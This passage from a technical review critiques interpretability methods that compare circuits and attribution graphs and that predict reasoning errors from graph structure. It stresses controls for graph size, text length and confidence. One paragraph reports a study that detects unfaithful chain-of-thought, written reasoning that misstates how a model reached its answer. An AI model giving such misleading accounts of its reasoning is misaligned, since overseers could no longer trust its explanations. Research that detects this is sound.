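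The division is consistent but small, since a score of 0.11 means the borrowed circuit recovers only 11% of the performance. Large circuits also tend to do better at other tasks. Still, measuring overlap alone would not have revealed the pattern.

### Different edges, same computation

Low overlap can also suggest a difference that doesn't exist. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows this with a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The task stayed the same, but the researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of all four. For each of the five conditions, they found three circuits in each of five Pythia models, using repeated patching instead of gradients.

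In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. This looks like evidence that the models process rare and common words differently. To test this, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found only for one band. If the added edges were specialised, they should mainly improve accuracy on that band. The last column shows the average accuracy gain on the other conditions as a share of the gain on that band.

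| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy. When the researchers replaced these models' internal state on a prompt from one band with their state on a prompt from another, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, as it did within a band. They call the misleading differences "phantom specialization". They suggest that models have several redundant routes for the same computation, and that small differences in the data determine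 which route the search keeps.

A test that never detects specialisation would give the same result, so the researchers also tried a case with a known difference. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models again found circuits with different edges that worked almost equally well across frequency bands.

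Wu and colleagues argue from the template results that a model may need a different circuit for every template, so that no complete circuit for a task exists. Most of their evidence is structural, although they describe one case in which a circuit from one prompt had the wrong effect on another. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would show how many of the structural differences matter.

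Researchers could run the same test on attribution graphs by taking the features that appear only in one prompt's graph, suppressing them on a related prompt where they are also active, and measuring the effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* doesn't show what the effect would be, because its nodes are whole heads and MLP blocks, and it doesn't establish whether features inside them are specialised.

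### Comparing wiring fingerprints

Researchers can't use any of these overlap measures to compare different models or transcoders. They need a fingerprint instead, and the main published example is the motif profile, a rescaled list of z-scores, from the census of 99 Neuronpedia graphs. Cosine similarity measures how alike two profiles are.

| What differs between the graphs | Similarity of profiles |
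|---|---|
| Category of prompt (nine categories) | 0.90 to 0.998 |
| Type of transcoder (21 prompts, Claude Haiku) | 0.981 |
| Model (Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, one prompt) | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Pruning threshold (one graph) | 0.84 to 0.99 |

The baseline for this measure, in the last row, covers almost the same range as the other rows, so the high values are weak evidence for the universal wiring pattern proposed in the write-up. Changing the pruning threshold on a single graph can alter its profile as much as changing the model. The differences between models could therefore come from pruning, and one prompt is not enough to tell.

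The profiles are also bound to be similar, because most of their entries hardly vary. The faulty null model made five patterns with two-way edges score about −16 on average, in a list where loops averaged 25.7 and chains 19.8. Take a graph with the same scores except that its loops are exactly as common as chance predicts, for a z-score of 0. Over these seven patterns, its similarity to the average graph would still be

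$$\sqrt{\frac{19.8^2 + 5 \times 16^2}{25.7^2 + 19.8^2 + 5 \times 16^2}} \approx 0.85$$

So a graph without the study's main finding would score about the same as a different model. Correcting the null model makes the measure even less useful. Forward-only graphs then have only two possible three-node profiles, so any two score either 1 or −1.

The census also tested whether the profiles cluster by task, using a permutation test that shuffled the category labels 10,000 times. No pair of categories was significantly more similar than random groups of graphs, but the test checks for a difference in the wrong direction. If tasks had distinctive wiring, their average profiles should be less similar to each other than those of random groups, because random groups mix all the tasks together. According to the write-up, random groups did resemble each other more closely than the real categories did.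 This may be a faint sign of differences between tasks, or it may reflect prompt length or wording.

The raw scores for 11 of the 16 patterns differed significantly between categories. However, the raw score for loops had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the number of edges, so categories whose prompts produce larger graphs will tend to have more extreme scores. Rescaling removes this correlation, but also most of the differences between tasks.

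The strongest evidence against the fingerprint comes from the 21 prompts traced with both types of transcoder. If the profile described how Claude processes each prompt, prompts with high loop scores under one transcoder should tend to have high scores under the other, but the correlation was about zero. The overall similarity of 0.981 therefore shows only that all the profiles look alike, and the differences between prompts do not carry over from one transcoder to the other.

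Subtracting the average profile before comparing graphs could make a fingerprint more sensitive by removing the part that all the graphs share. Using larger patterns or including the signs of edges could also help. Any new fingerprint should pass a test like the one with the two rules, by separating graphs that ablations have already shown to work differently. Otherwise, high similarity could mean either that the graphs are alike or that the measure can't detect their differences.

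### Comparing models fairly

Comparing models can go wrong in more ways, because many things change with the model. The prompts should be the same, and both models should give the same answer with similar confidence. Even then, the models may divide the text into different tokens. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle point out that Llama 3 treats numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, while Gemma 2 splits them into digits. An addition prompt will therefore have more token positions in Gemma, and its graph will probably have more nodes, even if both models add in the same way.

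Architecture affects the size of a graph more directly than the number of parameters does. Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers and heads, so its component graph has about 10,000 possible edges, while Pythia-410m's has about 81,000. Analysts should compare each graph with its own null model and report how many layers and nodes it has.

Pooling several models in one analysis can create false correlations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* pooled five models and found a correlation of 0.96 between relative circuit size and the share of a circuit's edges common to all conditions. The average correlation within single models was 0.01, so the pooled correlation comes almost entirely from differences between the models. Of 80 pairs of structural and functional measures, 47 had a pooled correlation that disappeared or reversed within models.

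The transcoders also need to match in type, relative size and number of features active per token. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the replacement scores of transcoders and neurons on 30 prompts, using equal numbers of active units. With roughly 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons, but another did not. Someone comparing two models with a different family for each could easily mistake the difference between families for a difference between the models.

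Using the same prompts makes such comparisons more precise, because each prompt serves as its own control. For example, Patel and colleagues reran their annotation pipeline on the same 100 questions about capitals with neurons in place of transcoder features, keeping the 150 most influential neurons in each graph after pruning. For network measures, a good design would use the same prompts in two models and at least two separately trained transcoders for each model. If graphs from two transcoders of one model differ as much as graphs from two models, the measure does not show a difference between the models.

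When one model is a fine-tuned version of another, the two can be compared without separate dictionaries. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds attribution graphs of the difference between a base model and a reasoning model. The nodes between the tokens and the output are features from transcoder adapters, which represent only what changed in the MLP layers. The edges include effects that pass through the base model's own MLP layers. This leaves fewer nodes to interpret, but it also means the graphs' density and loop counts aren't comparable with those of ordinary attribution graphs. The method can't compare unrelated models such as Gemma and Qwen.

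## Predicting behaviour from graph structure

Predicting a model's behaviour is a stricter test of graph statistics than comparing groups of graphs. Two groups can differ in density or loop counts for reasons unrelated to what the model does, but a statistic that predicts whether a new answer is correct must carry some information about the model, the prompt or both. The link between small-world networks and reasoning scores doesn't meet this standard because it relates averages for whole models. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead predict single outputs, mostly whether a piece of reasoning is correct. They generally do better than chance, but it is much harder to tell whether this comes from graph structure or from something simpler, such as prompt length.

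### A classifier for reasoning steps

The most detailed study introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which researchers at Meta released in October 2025 and revised in February 2026. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, examined chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a language model writes out before its final answer. Their hypothesis was that the attribution graphs of wrong steps differ in structure from those of correct ones. The method has four stages:

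1. Train a per-layer transcoder for each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on any token.
2. Let the model solve problems step by step, and trace one graph per step, with at most 4,096 feature nodes. Prune each graph to about 80% of its influence.
3. Convert each graph into a fixed list of statistics.
4. Train a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to predict from this list whether the step is correct.

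The statistics belong to three families:

- Global statistics include the number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, and the probability and entropy of the model's next-token prediction. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.
- Node statistics include influence scores, the average, maximum and spread of feature activations, and the number of features in each layer.
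- Topological statistics include the number of edges, their weights, the graph's density, degree and betweenness centrality, the number of disconnected pieces, and the shortest path from a prompt token to an output.

The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. For the first two, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only if a larger language model and a computer program both gave it. The GSM8K labels came from the larger model alone. On a sample of Boolean and arithmetic steps, that model's labels matched those of human annotators 84.1% of the time. The researchers also discarded every step after the first wrong one, since a later step can apply correct arithmetic to a wrong number.

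Zhao and colleagues traced each graph from the last token of a reasoning step. By then the model has already written its result, so the graph describes how it predicts the next token, not the calculation that produced the wrong number. They also tried tracing from the end of the previous step, before the error. This lowered the classifier's score from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on Boolean expressions, but made almost no difference on GSM8K. They suggest that the signs of an error are most complete once the step is finished. The later graphs may also partly reflect the model reading a mistake in its own text.

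### Scores and false alarms

Those scores are AUROC values, which measure how well a classifier ranks wrong steps above correct ones. If $s$ is the classifier's estimate that a step is wrong, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC} = 100 \times P\left(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

for a randomly chosen wrong step and a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The last column of the table gives the share of correct steps that CRV flags by mistake when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

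| Problems | Wrong steps | CRV | Best baseline | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 37.09% |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 79.17% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 79.61% |

CRV ranks steps better than every baseline on all three datasets, but wrong steps are so rare that most of its warnings would be false. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are wrong. To catch 114 of them, CRV would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so 3% of its warnings would be right. On Boolean expressions, about 0.24% would be right, only slightly better than picking steps at random. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument and say it takes too much computation to be a practical verifier.

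The comparison with the baselines also favours CRV. The best baseline in each row is a simple measure of the model's confidence, with no training on labelled steps, whereas CRV's classifier was trained on them and its inputs include two confidence measures. The trained baselines, which were probes on the model's activations, scored only 53 to 56. On two of the three datasets, the probes worked best on the token embeddings, before the model had done any processing, so they seem to have extracted little of the information in the activations. A more demanding baseline would train CRV's classifier on only the confidence measures and the length of the text.

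### What the topological features add

Zhao and colleagues removed one family of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic.

| Statistics used | AUROC | Loss | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | | 37.09% |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 | 1.58 | 39.19% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 2.85 | 44.54% |
| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 4.16 | 49.07% |

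Removing the topological statistics lowered performance the least. Without them, CRV still kept about 90% of its lead over the best baseline, so most of its predictive power on arithmetic doesn't depend on them. Changing the type of classifier made more difference. With all the statistics, logistic regression scored 89.5 on arithmetic, and a random forest scored 92.99.

The topological statistics may still be predictive by themselves, because the three families overlap (a graph with more nodes usually has more edges, for example) and the other two can replace some of what the classifier loses without them. Training a classifier on the topological statistics alone would show how predictive they are, but the paper doesn't report that test.

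The families also overlap. Edge weights count as topological but depend heavily on how strongly features are active, while influence scores count as node statistics even though they sum over paths and so depend on how the nodes are connected. A cleaner test would separate the measures that require edges from those that don't. The published ablation covers only arithmetic, where CRV works best.

The paper also shows that single statistics, such as graph density, differ significantly in distribution between correct and wrong steps. With thousands of steps, however, even a difference due entirely to text length can be highly statistically significant.

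### Transfer between tasks

If wrong reasoning had a general structural signature, a classifier trained on one kind of problem should work on another. Mostly it doesn't.

| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 61.58 | 45.77 | 65.18 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic | 69.59 | 92.47 | 55.11 | 90.51 | 76.45 |
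| GSM8K | 44.37 | 57.04 | 70.17 | 70.62 | 62.55 |

Only the transfer from arithmetic to Boolean expressions beats the baseline. Two of the scores are below 50, so the classifier ranked wrong steps as slightly less likely to be errors than correct ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different patterns of error. That may be right, but a classifier that had learned the typical length or wording of wrong steps in one dataset would also fail on another. Training on all three datasets together works fairly well, which fits both explanations because the classifier can learn separate rules for each dataset.

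*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies CRV to a related problem, detecting written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, CRV was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a method based on paraphrasing the reasoning. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 73.7% for a language model acting as judge. On two other datasets, CRV ran out of memory on a chip with 80 gigabytes.

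### Correcting an error with one feature

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to find features they could change to correct a mistake. In one case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the classifier's most important statistics pointed to an unusually high activation. The active feature was in the last layer and associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached the right answer, 147. In a second case, amplifying a multiplication feature changed the model's answer for −(5 + 4 × 9) from −42 to the correct −41.

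These interventions show that the features affect which operation the model chooses, and that CRV's statistics can help a researcher find them. They are not evidence that topology matters, because they didn't test whether changing density, path length or centrality would alter the answer. The clue in the first case was a high activation, which is visible without calculating any edges. A feature in the last layer also can't be a hub for other features, because all of its outgoing edges lead to outputs.

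The researchers call the first case a proof of concept, and they did not suppress another equally active feature as a control. To test whether topology helps identify which features to suppress, they could choose features from many wrong steps, once by topology and once by activation alone, and compare how many errors suppressing each set corrects and how many correct steps it spoils.

### Token graphs and retrieval failures

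*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) relies more directly on the connections in the graph. It examines systems that look up documents and give them to a language model along with the question. Such systems often answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. The researchers traced Llama 3 8B Instruct with transcoders, then added up the effects between all the features on one token and all those on another. The nodes of the resulting graphs are tokens, so the graphs show how information moves through the text but not which concepts are involved.

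Guo and colleagues compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers on each of three sets of questions that require combining several documents. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths, a higher average degree, a higher density and fewer groups of three unconnected tokens. They also had more "branching" triads and a lower maximum PageRank, a measure of how much of the flow a node receives. Guo and colleagues describe this as deeper and more evenly distributed reasoning, and report similar results for Qwen-3 8B.

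The six measures are not six independent findings. In a graph with $n$ nodes and density $D$, the average degree is exactly $2(n-1)D$. If each possible forward edge exists independently with probability $q$, the expected shares of unconnected and branching triads are

$$T_{\text{disc}} = (1-q)^3, \qquad T_{\text{branch}} = q^2(1-q)$$

Suppose each of the three possible edges among three tokens is present independently with probability $q$. Raising $q$ from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers the probability that all three are absent from 73% to 61%, and raises the probability that only two particular edges are present from 0.9% to 1.9%, with no other change in how the graph is organised. Longer paths are also more likely in a denser graph, so a difference in density alone could produce most of the reported pattern. The study is also inconsistent about branching, which it defines as two tokens feeding a third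 but interprets as one token feeding several others.

Guo and colleagues then trained a graph neural network on half of the graphs to detect wrong answers and tested it on the other half. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than asking the language model to judge its own answer, which was the only baseline. The network's inputs include whether each token belongs to the question, the documents or the answer, and one of its steps sums over all the tokens, so it can estimate the length of each part. The language model wrote out its reasoning, so the length of an answer could itself help predict whether it was wrong.

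On 667 questions with both relevant and distracting documents, wrong answers had relied less on connections within the question and more on text from the documents. In response, the researchers increased attention among question tokens by half in the early layers, halved early attention to the documents, and strengthened the question's role in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This supports their account of where information should flow, but they found the pattern on the same questions and don't compare the change with other ways of reweighting attention. The intervention was based on the flow between parts of the text and used none of the six graph measures.

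### How a graph score can hide sequence length

In *Interpreting Supervised Pairwise Graph Representations*, Brekin, Moldavskaya and colleagues (2026) show in a controlled setting how a graph can appear to add information when it only encodes length. They trained a very small transformer to reverse sequences, stopped training when it got 72.4% of them right, and tried to predict its errors.

Their graphs are not attribution graphs. Each node is one of the 64 numbers in the model's average internal state for a sequence. For each pair of numbers, a small classifier estimates the probability $q_{ij}$ that the output belongs to one of the two classes, correct or wrong, and the weight of the edge is

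$$w_{ij} = 2\left|q_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A strong edge thus means that the pair is clear evidence for one outcome or the other. A graph neural network then combines all the edges with the transformer's confidence.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length alone | 62.8 |
| Confidence alone | 79.9 |
| Graphs and confidence | 83.9 |
| Length and confidence | 84.0 |

Using the graphs along with confidence seems to raise the score by four points, but using sequence length instead of the graphs raises it by the same amount. The model's internal state encodes length almost perfectly, so any graph built from that state can encode it too. When Brekin and colleagues compared only sequences of equal length, the graph method did worse than confidence alone, scoring 80.6 against 81.7. The difference was small, but its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

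Graph statistics still differed strongly between correct and wrong outputs. For example, average betweenness was 0.0103 for correct outputs and 0.0084 for wrong ones (p ≈ $4 \times 10^{-21}$). This difference alone does not establish that errors come from weaker bottlenecks.

The same thing could happen with attribution graphs, since longer prompts produce more nodes. In CRV's arithmetic data, the model gave a wrong final answer to about 5% of problems with three operators and 47% of those with ten. Across the four levels of difficulty, the number of operators alone would predict a wrong final answer with an AUROC of about 75. It should predict errors in single steps less well, because longer problems also contain more correct steps. CRV still did best when Zhao and colleagues analysed problems with five, seven and ten operators separately, so problem length can't explain the whole result.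 But they didn't compare steps of the same kind or at the same position in the solution, and a step that only copies the expression is probably less likely to be wrong than one that multiplies.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same statistics to lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B, where position is a more serious problem. AUROC was 79.89 for Python, 72.21 for C++ and 68.06 for Java, while every baseline scored below 60. GPT-4o labelled the lines, and once one line broke the task's requirements, every later line also counted as wrong. Wrong lines therefore tend to come later, where the prompt is longer and the graph has more active features. A classifier that only estimated the line number could do well, especially on long programs. AUROC did rise with program length, from about 80 at 10 lines to nearly 92 at 30. *CodeCircuit* attributes the rise to the richer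 activations of longer sequences but doesn't compare lines at the same position. Transfer between programming languages was again weak, with scores of 53 to 62.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, used five path statistics to detect false answers about images, with an AUROC of 68. They tested only 150 examples and compared the result with guessing. The most important statistic was the distance in tokens between the ends of a path, which depends directly on the length of the text.

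### Controls for a claim about wiring

A prediction from graph structure is convincing only if simpler information can't match it. At least four comparisons are needed:

- **Graph size.** A classifier with only the numbers of nodes and edges shows how much size predicts. Researchers should then check whether other measures still help among graphs of similar size.
- **Prompt length and position.** Length can be a strong predictor by itself. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often match or beat more complex methods of detecting false answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) shows how to control for this. It divided outputs into four equal groups by length, and its detector, which uses the model's internal state, beat a language-model judge in each group.
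- **Output confidence.** The same kind of classifier should receive the probability and entropy of the model's prediction without the graph. Comparing a trained classifier with an untrained confidence score mixes up the value of the graph with the value of training.
- **Activation-only features.** A classifier should receive the number of active features, their layers and the strength of their activations, but nothing that requires edges. Only an improvement over this baseline is evidence for wiring.

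If steps from one problem appear in both the training and test data, the classifier may recognise the problem instead of the error.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used better controls than most studies in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They trained probes to detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, and traced what contributed to each probe's score instead of to an output token. A regression model then predicted each probe's accuracy from 35 statistics in the same three families as CRV's, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Predicting from the layer alone gave 0.08, and none of 200 runs with shuffled data came close to the real result. The data split kept all the data for each combination of concept and layer together.

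Even so, the training data could include the same concept at neighbouring layers, where probe accuracy is probably similar. Leaving out a whole concept would be a harder test. The statistics that distinguished good layers also included the strongest activation and the largest edge weight, so the correlation of 0.91 can't be attributed to wiring alone. The target was probe accuracy, a property of the language model's internal state that may not affect its output.

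Null models offer a more direct test. Researchers could rewire every graph while keeping its degrees, node order and layer-pair density, recalculate the topological statistics, and retrain the classifier. Rewiring would preserve size, density and degree but could change betweenness and path lengths. If the classifier did just as well on the rewired graphs, its success would not depend on which particular features are connected.
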